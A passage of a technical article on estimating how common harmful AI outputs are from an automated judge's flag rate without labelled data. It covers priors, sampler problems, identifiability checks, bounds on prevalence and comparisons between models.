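Two cases are useful for testing a program. With 5 flags in 100 outputs, the mean should be close to 4.6% and the standard deviation close to 3.3 points. Replacing G with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at a flag rate of 5% gives the limiting posterior, which should put about 78% of the probability below a prevalence of 5%.

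### Why general-purpose samplers struggle

Many analysts would instead give the model to a general-purpose program that uses *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), which moves through the possible values of the unknowns in small random steps and records the values it visits. As verdicts accumulate, the ridge becomes very thin but keeps its length. Most steps of a reasonable size would leave the ridge, so the program has to move along it in tiny ones.

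Pirikahu and colleagues measured the effect using data on 380 New Zealand abattoir workers, whose exposure to the bacterium *leptospira* had been assessed with an imperfect test. Their model has five unknowns and three equations. They counted how many independent draws each method's output was worth, and then repeated the exercise with every count in the data multiplied by 10 and by 100. For the share of workers exposed, 1,000 steps of a common MCMC method, the Gibbs sampler, were worth:

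- 50 independent draws with 380 workers,
- 5 with 3,800,
- 0.6 with 38,000.

In a version of Gustafson's approach, which reweights independent draws, 1,000 reweighted draws were worth about 850 unweighted ones at every sample size. Gustafson's weights contain 1/J², while the weights for the judge contain 1/J, because in Gustafson's case the test is applied separately to workers with and without flu-like symptoms.

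A chain that moves slowly along the ridge may cover only part of it, which makes the estimated range of prevalences too narrow. This becomes more likely as the number of verdicts grows, so an analyst who doesn't check for it could see the interval shrink and think the extra verdicts had narrowed it. Gustafson's calculation avoids the problem because it handles the flag rate with an exact formula and draws the error rates directly from the prior.

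## How much of the answer comes from the prior

Once the verdicts have fixed the flag rate at 5%, the posterior for prevalence depends only on the prior. Four priors that a careful person might choose give posterior means of 50%, 24.5%, 11.4% and 3.3%.

### Four priors, one flag rate

All four priors treat every prevalence from 0 to 1 as equally likely. They differ only in what they assume about the judge:

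- *Fully flat*: Se and Sp are each uniform from 0 to 1.
- *Better than chance*: the same, but restricted to judges with J > 0.
- *Sensitive judge*: Se is uniform from 0.6 to 1 and Sp from 0.9 to 1, as in the worked example of the limiting posterior.
- *Cautious judge*: Se is uniform from 0.2 to 1 and Sp from 0.99 to 1. This judge rarely flags harmless outputs but may miss most of the harmful ones.

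After unlimited verdicts at a 5% flag rate, the posteriors for π are:

| Prior | Possible prevalences | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Central 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully flat | 0–100% | 50% | 50% | 36 points | 1.0–99.0% |
| Better than chance | 0–100% | 24.5% | 13.7% | 26 points | 0.5–90.6% |
| Sensitive judge | 0–8.3% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 2.0 points | 0.2–7.1% |
| Cautious judge | 4.0–25% | 11.4% | 10.2% | 5.3 points | 4.6–22.3% |

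The last two rows come from Gustafson's density with different bounds. The first two need a short calculation. Because π starts out flat, its limiting posterior is proportional to the probability density of a 5% flag rate at each π. Under the fully flat prior, correct flags make up a share x of all outputs that is uniform from 0 to π, and false flags a share that is uniform from 0 to 1 − π. The joint density of the two shares is 1/[π(1 − π)], and they must add up to q. So the density of q is 1/[π(1 − π)] times the length of the range that x can cover, which gives

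- 1/(1 − π) for π below q,
- q/[π(1 − π)] for π between q and 1 − q,
- 1/π for π above 1 − q.

A judge that is better than chance must have a sensitivity above q, so x must also exceed πq. That shortens the range and gives

- (1 − q)/(1 − π) for π below q,
- q/π for π above q.

The fully flat prior gives a mean of 50% because it treats every judge and its mirror image as equally likely. The mean would be 50% whether the judge flagged 1% of outputs or 99%. Seeing a 5% flag rate even increases the uncertainty, raising the standard deviation from 29 points to 36. If half the outputs are harmful, a 5% flag rate requires both the sensitivity and the false-positive rate to be below 10%. If almost none are harmful, only the false-positive rate has to be low. A 5% flag rate is therefore about five times as probable at a prevalence near 0 or 100% as at 50%, so the posterior is highest at both ends.

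Requiring J > 0 removes the mirror images and halves the mean, but it leaves a long upper tail, with 35% of the probability on prevalences above 25%. At those prevalences, a judge that flags 5% of outputs must miss more than four-fifths of the harmful ones, and such judges are common under this prior. *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*, by Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues, makes the corresponding distinction for misclassified data in general. Constraints suggested by the structure of the problem can remove the ambiguity from swapping labels, but the remaining ambiguity calls for informative priors.

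The sensitive-judge prior excludes harm rates above 8.3% because it rules out sensitivities below 0.6. The cautious-judge prior differs in two ways, and both raise the estimate. Raising the minimum specificity from 0.9 to 0.99, while keeping the minimum sensitivity at 0.6, increases the mean from 3.3% to 5.9%, because false positives can then account for at most one percentage point of the 5% flag rate. Also lowering the minimum sensitivity to 0.2 increases the mean to 11.4%, because the judge may then be missing a lot of harm.

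Two colleagues could read the same documentation and one could adopt the sensitive-judge prior while the other adopts the cautious-judge prior. Each would then give about 62% of their posterior probability to prevalences that the other considers impossible, and more verdicts would not bring them closer together.

### Why a flat prior is not neutral

A prior that is flat in one respect favours some values in others, even though people often choose a flat prior here to avoid favouring any value and let the data determine the answer. Before any verdicts, the fully flat prior gives a probability of only 1.1% to a flag rate of 5% or less, and 90% to more than a tenth of all outputs being harmful. The better-than-chance version implies that the judge will, on average, flag a third of harmless outputs. Hardly anyone who has used an AI judge believes these things. These assumptions would matter little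 in an identified problem, where the data would soon correct them, but here the verdicts correct only the one about the flag rate.

Flatness also depends on how we describe the problem. Precision w (the share of flagged outputs that are harmful) and the share v of cleared outputs that are harmful describe the same situations as Se, Sp and π do. Someone could make w and v flat, again requiring the judge to be better than chance, which means w > v. Their means would be 2/3 and 1/3, and at a 5% flag rate the mean prevalence would be

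0.05 × 2/3 + 0.95 × 1/3 = 35%.

With Se, Sp and π flat, the same professed ignorance gave 24.5%. Neither choice has a better claim to be the neutral one.

A prior that is flat in π also poorly represents ignorance of how common harm is, because it makes a prevalence between 10% and 100% a hundred times as likely as one between 0.1% and 1%. Someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude might instead spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of π, from 0.01% to 100%. With the rest of the sensitive-judge prior unchanged, this lowers the posterior mean from 3.3% to 1.0% and the median from 3.2% to 0.26%. When harm is rare, the choice of prior on π can affect the answer more than any assumption about the judge.

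Enough data will overwhelm the prior on the flag rate, but not the prior on the rate of harm. The table already assumes unlimited verdicts, and its means still range from 3.3% to 50%. Dendukuri and Joseph suggest, as a rough rule, that a useful answer needs informative priors on at least as many unknowns as a non-Bayesian would have to fix. For a single judge, that means two of the three unknowns.

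More data do not even guarantee an improvement on the initial guess. Dendukuri and Joseph cite Neath and Samaniego's result that, for a single diagnostic test, many priors lead to a posterior mean closer to the truth than the prior mean, but some lead to a worse one, however large the sample. In the running example, suppose the true prevalence is 1.25% and the judge's specificity is 0.96. Somebody initially expects a prevalence of exactly 1.25%, but is certain that the judge clears at least 97% of harmless outputs. From a 5% flag rate, they must then conclude that at least 2.1% of outputs are harmful.

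Wide priors err on the safe side by producing wide intervals, but this caution has limits. In *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, Gelman and Carpenter (2020) analysed the Santa Clara antibody survey, where 50 of 3,330 people tested positive. Unlike someone using an AI judge without labelled data, they had 13 earlier studies of the test's specificity and three of its sensitivity. They allowed both rates to vary from study to study. With a weak prior on how much the rates vary, the 95% interval for prevalence ran from 0 to 16%, even though only 1.5% of the sample had tested positive. With a stronger prior, it ran from 0.1% to 2.1%.

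The 16% came from uncertainty about the test's sensitivity. Three studies give little information about how much sensitivity varies, so the weak prior allowed for a test that detected only 6.5% of infections. Gelman and Carpenter did not believe the sensitivity could be that low, and they describe the result as an example of how wide priors of this type can dominate the data. They responded by putting what they did believe into the prior. They add that a non-Bayesian analysis would also have required a choice about what to assume. The survey's own team had assumed that the error rates did not vary at all, which is a stronger assumption than either prior.

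### The refugees again

A published estimate can also depend mostly on expert opinion. To analyse the Cambodian refugees' tests for *Strongyloides*, Joseph and colleagues consulted a panel at the McGill Centre for Tropical Diseases, reviewed the literature, and chose a range for each error rate that should contain the true value with 95% probability. They had little idea how common the parasite was, so they gave its prevalence a uniform prior from 0 to 1.

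| | Stool examination | Blood test |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 40 of 162 (25%) | 125 of 162 (77%) |
| Prior range for sensitivity | 5–45% | 65–95% |
| Prior range for specificity | 90–100% | 35–100% |
| Median prevalence from this test alone | 74% | 80% |
| 95% interval from this test alone | 41–98% | 23–99% |

The stool examination found the parasite in a quarter of the refugees, but the analysis based on it estimates the prevalence at about three-quarters, with an interval that excludes the observed 25%. The entire upward correction depends on the panel's view that the examination misses most infections. That view is reasonable because a technician has to see the parasite under a microscope, but more stool samples could not have confirmed it.

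The blood test gives a median close to its raw rate, but the interval is 76 points wide. Much of that width comes from the panel's uncertainty about false positives. When Joseph and colleagues fixed the test's sensitivity at 80% and its specificity at 70%, the interval shrank to 78–99%. Both analyses used the same number of positives, so the extra precision came entirely from assuming the error rates were known.

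The two medians are much closer to each other than the raw rates of 25% and 77% are. This is mild evidence that the panel's ranges are sensible, because badly wrong ranges could have produced conflicting answers. The evidence is only mild because intervals this wide would overlap under many other ranges too.

Combining the tests narrowed the interval to 52–91%. Joseph and colleagues then checked how much this result depended on the panel's prior ranges. Widening every range by ten points changed the interval to 41–91%, and narrowing every range by ten points changed it to 58–94%. The lower end moved most, partly because specificity cannot exceed 100%, so widening its range can only add lower values, which imply more false positives and fewer infections. Joseph and colleagues recommend reporting results for a range of priors when experts disagree strongly.

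### Checks on a fitted model

For a single judge, we can use algebra to find which part of the answer comes from the prior. Real analyses often have many more unknowns, and nobody may have worked out which of them the data determine. Statisticians have several checks for a fitted model. The judge that flags 5% is a useful test of these checks because we know what the results should be.

**Overlap of prior and posterior.** If the data have taught us nothing about a quantity, its posterior will look like its prior. In *Discussion on identifiability and Bayesian inference* (2022), Liza Semenova traces a measure of this to Garrett and Zeger (2000), *Latent class model diagnosis*. One draws both densities on the same axes and computes the area that lies under both:

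overlap = ∫ min{prior density, posterior density} dπ.

If the prior and posterior are identical, their overlap is 100%. Analysts have treated an overlap above 35% as a sign of weak identification. *Population estimates of Bornean orang-utans using Bayesian analysis*, for example, uses that threshold to judge which of its estimates are reliable.

The overlap is 74% for the fully flat prior, 60% for the better-than-chance prior, 20% for the cautious-judge prior and 8% for the sensitive-judge prior. The check flags only the first two, although the verdicts don't identify π under any of the four. It misses the other two because, like any measure of how far beliefs have moved, it counts indirect learning in full.

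The overlap check can also raise false alarms. If someone has already seen 10,000 verdicts and collects 10,000 more with the same flag rate, the prior and posterior for that rate will overlap by about 83%. This exceeds the 35% threshold even though the flag rate is identified. Semenova notes both weaknesses, and adds that people have used the threshold only with uniform priors and that it would be hard to calibrate for others.

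Subhash Lele and colleagues introduced data cloning, a method that copies the dataset K times and fits the model as if K independent teams had observed the same data. With verdict counts, this just means multiplying by K, so for K = 10, 5 flags in 100 outputs become 50 in 1,000. *Data Cloning*, a help page for the wildlife survey program MARK, describes the same shortcut.

Copying adds no information about the world, but it makes the likelihood steeper, which weakens the prior wherever the likelihood has any slope. The posterior variance of a quantity that the data determine should fall as 1/K. For one that they don't determine, Campbell and Lele (2013), in *An ANOVA Test for Parameter Estimability using Data Cloning*, explain that the posterior converges to the prior restricted to the values that fit the data best. For the judge, that is the limiting posterior. Under the sensitive-judge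 prior, cloning gives:

| Copies | Standard deviation of π | Variance relative to one copy | Expected if π were identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 points | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.1 points | 0.40 | about 0.1 |
| 100 | 2.0 points | 0.35 | about 0.01 |

Cloning therefore detects the case that the overlap check missed. *dclone* (Sólymos, 2010), which presents software for the method, gives an example with two sources of variation where the data identify only their sum. The largest variance in the joint posterior rose from 0.03 with one copy of the data to 1.86 with 50 copies. It would have fallen towards zero if each source were identified.

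A failed cloning check doesn't reveal why it failed. *Identifiability analysis using data cloning* points out that a dataset may be unable to determine a quantity only because it is small, noisy or badly sampled, in which case more or better data of the same kind could still help. For unlabelled verdicts, the proof that every prevalence fits already rules out that explanation, but in a more complicated model an analyst would have to find the cause.

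An analyst can also refit the model to a dataset ten times as large, either simulated or collected, and check how much the posterior narrows. The standard deviation of an identified quantity should fall by a factor of about 3.2. This check can mislead if the first dataset is small. For the judge, going from 100 verdicts to 1,000 still narrows the posterior noticeably, although further verdicts narrow it very little. It is safer to start from a large dataset, where almost all the sampling error has gone.

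The most direct check is to change the prior and see whether the answer changes. Campbell and Lele make this a formal test by combining it with data cloning, which fits the model to multiple copies of the data. They fit the model under several very different priors and several numbers of copies, and first confirm that adding copies no longer moves the posterior means. They then test whether the means differ between priors by more than the simulation's random error. In a model of nylon production with six reaction parameters, the means under four priors did not differ significantly for four of the parameters (p-values from 0.27 to 0.86), but did for the other two (p-values below 10⁻⁸).

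Refitting a large model for each prior can be slow. Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou (2014), in *A Bayesian Partial Identification Approach to Inferring the Prevalence of Accounting Misconduct*, avoid this. US regulators publish the cases of misconduct that they catch, so the data can be used to estimate how likely a firm is to cheat and be caught, but not what share of cheating firms are caught. That share plays the same role as the judge's sensitivity. Hahn and colleagues simulate the probability that a firm cheats and is caught once, then combine the same draws with as many priors for the share caught as they like. An analyst could reuse draws of the flag rate in the same way.

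The usefulness of this check depends on which priors are compared. A team that varied only the minimum specificity, between 0.8 and 0.95, would get the same limiting posterior every time and might report that its result was robust without having varied the assumption that produced it. Comparing only means or medians can also miss differences in spread. The fully flat prior and a prior that makes w and v flat without requiring J > 0 both give a mean of 50%, but their standard deviations are 36 and 27 points, respectively. In Gelman and Carpenter's analysis, the median prevalence was 1.6% under both the weak prior and the stronger one, but the upper end of the interval fell from 16% under the weak prior to 2.1% under the stronger one.

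All four checks assume that the model's structure is correct. A model that wrongly treats ten identical readings of each output as independent would pass them all. Its posterior would differ greatly from a flat prior, cloning would shrink the variance at the right rate, and every reasonable prior would give the same answer of 5%, even if all the flagged outputs were harmless.

### Slow sampling as a symptom

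Sometimes the first sign of trouble is that the software takes a very long time to run, because the sampler must move along the ridge in tiny steps. Increasing the number of verdicts from 10,000 to a million makes the judge's ridge ten times thinner but does not shorten it.

*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, the method used by the statistics program Stan, simulates a particle sliding over the posterior and uses the local slope to steer it. On a ridge, the slope points almost directly towards the crest, so it gives little guidance about which way to move along the ridge. Stan normally runs the simulation until the particle starts to turn back, which can take many steps on a very long ridge.

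Stan's *Problematic Posteriors* fits three models to the same 100 observations to measure the problems that arise when the data can't separate two unknowns. One model has a single unknown average, and the other two replace it with the sum of two unknowns.

| Model | Steps per draw | Effective draws of the average per second |
|---|---|---|
| One unknown | about 3 | 31,000 |
| Two unknowns, weak prior | about 150 | 1,900 |
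| Two unknowns, no proper prior | about 1,400 | 200 |

The middle model works only because a proper prior gives the ridge ends. Stan's guide warns that if the prior is too vague, this solves the problem only in theory, and sampling will still be difficult. The guide also describes slow sampling as useful because it alerts the analyst to the problem. Gibbs sampling, an older method that updates one unknown at a time, can appear to run quickly and smoothly on the same model while failing to explore the ridge.

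A fast run without warnings is no evidence that the data have identified anything. Semenova fitted a model in which only the product of two unknowns mattered, with uniform priors from 0 to 10 on both, and Stan converged well with no warnings. The three unknowns here, π, Se and Sp, are also bounded, between 0 and 1, so their ridge is short enough for a sampler to cover when there are few verdicts. An analyst can also eliminate the slowness by sampling q, w and v instead, because the verdicts constrain only q and the ridge becomes a simple block. If the analyst carries over the same prior, with its Jacobian, the program will finish sooner and return the same posterior for the prevalence.

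## What the verdicts establish without expert labels

The four priors lead to different estimates of how common harm is, but some conclusions hold under every prior that satisfies a stated premise. These conclusions concern the judge's error rates, the limits on prevalence, and comparisons between two sets of outputs, and each follows from the flag-rate equation in a line or two of algebra.

### What the flag rate implies about the judge

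The flag rate is a weighted average of two rates: the sensitivity, with weight π, and the false-positive rate, with weight 1 − π. An average lies between the things it averages. If the judge is better than chance, the false-positive rate is the smaller of the two, so

1 − Sp ≤ q ≤ Se.

A judge that flags 5% of outputs therefore has a specificity of at least 95% and a sensitivity of at least 5%.

The limit on specificity is the useful one because it lets a developer rule out, without any labels, that the judge wrongly flags a tenth of harmless outputs. With 500 flags in 10,000 outputs, we can be 95% confident that q is below about 5.4% and specificity is therefore above 94.6%. But the judge would also have a specificity of 95% if every flag were false. Specificity is also an average over the harmless outputs in this traffic, so the judge could still flag every output in some small class of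 them, such as violent fiction.

Unless we assume that J is above zero, we know only that one of the two rates is at most 5% and the other is at least 5%, but we don't know which is which.

Even without any premise, the sensitivity is at most q/π, because π·Se can't exceed q. If somebody has good reason to think that 10% of the traffic is harmful, and the judge flags only 5%, they can conclude that the judge misses at least half of the harmful traffic.

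### Limits on the prevalence

To say anything about π itself, we need minimum values for the judge's accuracy. Suppose Se is at least a and Sp at least b. At a given prevalence π, the lowest flag rate such a judge can produce is aπ, which happens when it has the minimum sensitivity and no false positives. The highest is π + (1 − π)(1 − b), when it catches all the harm and has as many false positives as the premise allows. Every flag rate in between is possible. So π fits the observed flag rate exactly when

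aπ ≤ q ≤ π + (1 − π)(1 − b).

The left side gives π ≤ q/a. The right side rearranges to b(1 − π) ≤ 1 − q, which gives π ≥ 1 − (1 − q)/b. Since π also lies between 0 and 1,

max{0, 1 − (1 − q)/b} ≤ π ≤ min{1, q/a}.

Gustafson's uniform prior gave this same range. Chen and colleagues prove that the range also holds for average scores, and that with two possible verdicts nobody can narrow it without another assumption.

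Each limit depends on only one of the two minimums. For q = 5%:

| Minimum specificity b | Lowest possible π | | Minimum sensitivity a | Highest possible π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or less | 0% | | 0.20 | 25% |
| 0.96 | 1.0% | | 0.50 | 10% |
| 0.98 | 3.1% | | 0.60 | 8.3% |
| 0.99 | 4.0% | | 0.84 | 6.0% |
| 1 | 5% | | 1 | 5% |

The lower limit is above zero only when q exceeds 1 − b, meaning there are more flags than false positives alone could produce. If the judge is better than chance, as assumed, its specificity is at least 95%, which is just short of what would raise the limit above zero. Knowing that specificity is strictly above 95% would prove that some harm exists, but that knowledge must come from a source other than the verdicts.

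The requirement is strict for rare harms. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers rated 0.076% of Claude conversations as having severe reality distortion. To conclude from that figure alone that any severe cases occurred, a reader would have to know that the classifiers wrongly give this rating to fewer than 0.076% of conversations without severe reality distortion.

It may be easier to put a minimum on the judge's precision, w. Since π = q·w + (1 − q)·v, the prevalence is at least q·w. If at least one flag in five is right, then at least 1% of outputs are harmful. This bound is also one of Chen and colleagues' results.

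Graded scores help once we assume minimum accuracies, although they did not help when we assumed only that harmful outputs tend to score higher. Suppose harmful outputs score at least 0.7 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. If 80% of outputs were harmful, their average score could not exceed that of the top-scoring 80%. So if the top-scoring 80% average below 0.7, the prevalence cannot be 80%. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that answers five times per output, with a true prevalence of 65%, and assumed that harmful outputs average at least 0.7 and harmless ones at most 0.3. The mean score alone put the prevalence between 38% and 81%, and the full distribution of scores put it between 48% and 78%.

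Several judges can be combined by keeping only the prevalences that fit all of them, with no assumption about whether they err independently. For the three toxicity judges, minimums derived from expert labels gave ranges of 47–74% for GPT-4, 35–79% for GPT-4 Turbo and 11–91% for Claude-2. The true prevalence was 65%. GPT-4's range lies inside the other two, so adding the two weaker judges does not narrow it.

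### When verdicts refute an assumption

A single judge's flag rate can never disprove a claim that its sensitivity and specificity meet given minimums. A perfect judge meets any minimums, and it would produce any flag rate q if the prevalence of harm π equaled q. Flag counts therefore cannot disprove a vendor's claim that a judge has "at least 90% sensitivity and specificity."

Refutation becomes possible when the prior also limits the prevalence. Suppose a team is certain that at most 1% of its traffic is harmful and that the judge clears at least 99% of harmless outputs. The highest flag rate it can then expect is

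0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.99%.

That is about 199 flags in 10,000 outputs. If the judge flags 500, the excess is more than 20 standard deviations, and at least one of the two beliefs is wrong, but the team cannot tell which from the verdicts. Keeping the belief about harm implies a false-positive rate of at least 4.04%, while keeping the belief about the judge implies that at least 4.04% of the traffic is harmful. These two conclusions call for opposite responses. A Bayesian program given this prior might not warn anybody of the conflict. It might return a posterior concentrated at the edge of the prior, with π close to 1% and Sp close to 0.99.

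A flag rate within the range a prior allows doesn't confirm that prior. All four of the earlier priors allow a 5% flag rate, so the verdicts don't rule out any of them.

Verdicts from two judges can disprove assumed minimums for sensitivity and specificity that one judge's verdicts can't. Suppose an analyst had assumed that both tests given to the Cambodian refugees had a sensitivity of at least 0.6 and a specificity of at least 0.9. The stool examination was positive for 24.7%, which would put the prevalence at no more than 41%. The blood test was positive for 77.2%, which would put it at no less than 75%. Both can't be true, so the assumption is wrong for at least one test. Graded scores from a single judge can also disprove assumptions about its average scores. If a judge gives every output a score of 0.5, its average can't be 0.7 for harmful outputs or 0.3 for harmless ones.

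For sampled data, Chen and colleagues propose measuring how far the observed proportions would have to move to fit the assumptions. If that distance is larger than sampling error could plausibly produce, the analyst rejects the assumptions. Chen and colleagues suggest that the test could detect when a panel of judges has stopped being informative on a new kind of traffic, though only if the change shows up in the verdicts.

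### A judge that flags nothing

If q is exactly zero, then π·Se and (1 − π)(1 − Sp) are both zero, since neither can be negative. So either no output is harmful, or the judge's sensitivity is zero.

If the judge clears every case, assuming that J is above zero would imply that there is no harm at all, because the assumption rules out a judge with zero sensitivity, whose J = Sp − 1 is never positive. But a long run of clearances puts in doubt whether the judge can detect this kind of harm, so the conclusion depends entirely on the assumption.

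The conclusion is also fragile, because q can only be estimated from a sample. If the judge flags none of 10,000 outputs, we can say with 95% confidence only that q is below about 0.03%. Any flag rate above zero is compatible with any prevalence, so 10% of the outputs could still be harmful if the judge caught fewer than one harmful output in 300. If we knew that the judge's sensitivity was at least 0.6, the same bound on q would limit the prevalence to about 0.05%.

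*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a check that gave no warning about a system that did have faults. The system was an agent that takes orders in English and Mandarin for a coffee brand in Singapore. A program generated test conversations of five to nine customer turns. A language model scored each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and a separate gate decided whether the conversation had failed. Human reviewers then read the full transcripts, including the agent's calls to its ordering tools, and recorded problems such as phantom items in the cart or orders placed without a clear confirmation.

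In one batch the reviewers found nine recurring patterns of failure, and the gate had caught two of them, a recall of 22% (95% interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations the gate flagged none, while the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, so the gate's recall was zero, with an upper confidence limit of 14%. The reviewers counted distinct defects rather than defective conversations, so the 23 does not give a prevalence. It may also be an undercount. When two annotators independently read 80 conversations, one marked 15 as defective and the other 9, and most of their disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed.

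The gate never used the language model's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the gate passed all 220, even though the model wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of them. In an earlier set of 381, the gate failed 121, or 32%, every time because the agent had not responded. Neither the 0% nor the 32% failure rate measured conversation quality. Zero sensitivity can come from the judge or from the software around it, and the flag rate does not show which.

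Zhang and colleagues conclude that a 0% flag rate cannot bound the true rate without independent human data. This is true when the gate's sensitivity is unknown. If we knew that the gate caught at least 20% of defective conversations, zero flags in 100 conversations would limit the defective share to about 15%.

### Comparing two models or two months

Developers often care less about the level of harm than about whether it has gone up, or which of two models is worse. Suppose one judge reads both sets of outputs and has the same Se and Sp on both. The flag-rate equation holds for each set, and subtracting one from the other removes the false-positive rate:

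q₁ − q₂ = J(π₁ − π₂).

If the judge is better than chance, J is positive, so the set with the higher flag rate has more harm. Since J is at most 1, the true gap in harm is at least as large as the gap in flag rates. For example, if such a judge flagged 5% of outputs last month and 7% this month, harm has risen by at least two percentage points.

The proportional change also has a minimum. The ratio of the two prevalences is (q₁ − f)/(q₂ − f), where f is the shared false-positive rate. Subtracting f from both parts of a ratio above one makes the ratio larger, so a rise in the flagged share from 5% to 7% means that harm has grown by at least 40%. If Se = 0.84 and Sp = 0.96, harm has tripled, from 1.25% to 3.75%.

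Without more assumptions, the verdicts put no useful upper limit on the rise in harm. A judge with a sensitivity of 7% and a false-positive rate of 5% would give the same two flag rates if the traffic went from entirely harmless to entirely harmful. Assuming J is at least 0.5 limits the rise to four percentage points.

This is one of the few questions for which it is worth collecting more verdicts. With 10,000 outputs a month, the 95% interval for the gap in flag rates runs from about 1.3 to 2.7 points, so we can safely conclude that there was a rise of at least 1.3 points. With a million outputs a month, we could conclude that the rise was at least 1.9 points.

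In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove the result about order for any number of models. With two possible scores, one better-than-chance judge is enough to identify the ranking if its error rates are the same for every model. If a judge may treat its own answers differently, two such judges and at least four models are enough, because each judge can rank the other against the models that are not judges.

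With three or more levels the result fails, even if the judge's error rates are the same for every model. Suppose a judge rates the outputs of models A and B as follows, and we score mild harm as 1 and severe harm as 2:

| | None | Mild | Severe | Average if the judge is perfect | Average if it rates half of severe outputs as mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 24% | 6% | 0.36 | 0.42 |
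| Model B | 77% | 12% | 11% | 0.34 | 0.45 |

In the last column, the true shares of severe harm are double the reported ones, which worsens model B's result more. The two judges produce the same ratings but imply opposite rankings, and no amount of data from this judge would show which ranking is right.

Using two verdicts does not entirely avoid this problem. If a judge flags 95% of severe harm but only half of mild harm, its overall sensitivity depends on the mix of the two. Suppose 2% of outputs were harmful last month, all severely, and 3% are harmful this month, all mildly. With a false-positive rate of 4% in both months, the flag rate falls from 5.8% to 5.4% while harm rises by half. The assumption that both months share the same error rates is false even though the judge has not changed, because its sensitivity fell from 95% to 50%.

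### When the error rates are not shared

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the premise on exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, whose correct answers are known. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. A judge then read each model's reasoning, without the final answer, and decided whether it led to the right answer. A positive verdict here means "correct".

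In biology, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, a lead of 4.8 points for Gemma. The verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, instead put Gemma 12.7 points behind (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3). The judge's J was 0.094 on Gemma's answers and 0.382 on Qwen's. Anyone who assumed that the judge had the same error rates on both models would have concluded that Qwen was better by at least 12.7 points. Correcting both models' results with the error rates measured on Qwen increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind.

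A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, made the same mistake, so agreement between judges was no protection. Over the four subjects that Fiedler reports, the gaps in accuracy (Gemma 3 minus Qwen, in percentage points) were:

| Subject | True gap | According to Mistral Large | According to Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | −4.0 |
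| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +1.2 |

Five of the eight comparisons have the wrong sign. In engineering, Mistral Large's verdicts gave the right order but a gap nearly eight times too large. Apart from sampling error, this could not happen if both sides of the comparison had the same error rates.

This is a hard test because Fiedler chose two models of similar accuracy. Rankings hold up better when models differ widely. Vossler and colleagues had two fairly weak judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, score 19 models on several benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, the ranking by average score had a correlation of 0.88 with the true ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Individual ranks were much less reliable. Intervals that allowed only for sampling error contained a model's true rank 47% of the time. Intervals from a Bayesian model that let the judges' behaviour vary between the models being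 scored were wider, but contained the true rank every time.

They also work out when a judge whose error rates differ between two models is certain to rank them correctly, whatever their prevalences. Essentially, the judge must flag both harmful and harmless outputs at least as often for the more harmful model as for the other. Nobody could check this from verdicts alone, because it requires knowing which model is more harmful.

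A more practical question is how large a difference in error rates it would take to produce the observed gap. Writing f₁ and f₂ for the two false-positive rates, and J₁ for the judge's J on the first set, the general equation is

q₁ − q₂ = J₁(π₁ − π₂) + π₂(Se₁ − Se₂) + (1 − π₂)(f₁ − f₂).

Only the first term reflects a real difference, and in the biology case it is less than half a point. The second term is about −17 points because Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, and correct answers were common.

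When harm is rare, the weights are reversed. If 1.25% of last month's outputs were harmful, even a rise in sensitivity from 0.84 to 1 would add only 0.2 points to the flag rate. A rise in the false-positive rate from 4% to 6% would add two points, enough to explain the whole increase from 5% to 7% with no change in harm. More violent fiction in the traffic might be enough to cause such a rise. To conclude that harm has risen, the developer needs some reason to believe that the false-positive rate rose by less than about 1.8 points.

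## Whether the credible interval and its shape can be trusted

The sensitive-judge prior makes every prevalence equally likely, with sensitivity uniform from 0.6 to 1 and specificity uniform from 0.9 to 1. After unlimited verdicts at a 5% flag rate, it gives a 95% credible interval for prevalence of 0.2% to 7.1%. Intervals computed this way contain the true prevalence 95% of the time on average over the prior. But for a particular judge and body of traffic, as verdicts accumulate, the interval contains the true prevalence either almost always or almost never.

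### Coverage averaged over the prior

Imagine a long series of studies. In each one, somebody draws π, Se and Sp at random from the prior, generates n verdicts D from those values, and computes a 95% credible interval I(D). The share of studies in which the interval contains the true prevalence is

P(π ∈ I(D)) = E[ P(π ∈ I(D) | D) ] = E[0.95] = 0.95.

The first step averages over the possible verdicts. The second step holds because I(D) contains 95% of the posterior probability for every D, and the posterior is the correct conditional distribution when the true values come from the prior. The argument doesn't depend on n or on identification. Gustafson calls this result the calibration property and stresses that it is exact at every sample size.

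The weak assumption is that the true values come from the prior. Under the sensitive-judge prior, most of the traffic is harmful in half of the imagined studies. Suppose instead that the prevalence π is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 100%, while the error rates still follow the prior. Among studies with a 5% flag rate, the interval from 0.2% to 7.1% then contains the true prevalence only 57% of the time. When the interval misses, the true prevalence is nearly always below 0.2%. Prevalences that low are realistic, since the rates that Anthropic and OpenAI published for their most serious categories are between 0.07% and 0.15%.

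This failure is easy to avoid. The interval is *equal-tailed*, meaning it leaves out 2.5% of the posterior probability at each end. A *highest-posterior-density* interval instead leaves out the least plausible values, which here are all at the top, so it runs from 0 to 6.6%. It would contain the truth in 99% of the same series of studies. Both are 95% credible intervals from the same posterior. With this much data, the two would be almost identical if the quantity were identified.

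### Coverage at one fixed truth

A developer with one judge and one body of traffic may want to know how often the interval would contain the true prevalence, π₀, if they repeated the sampling. Let q₀ be the true flag rate.

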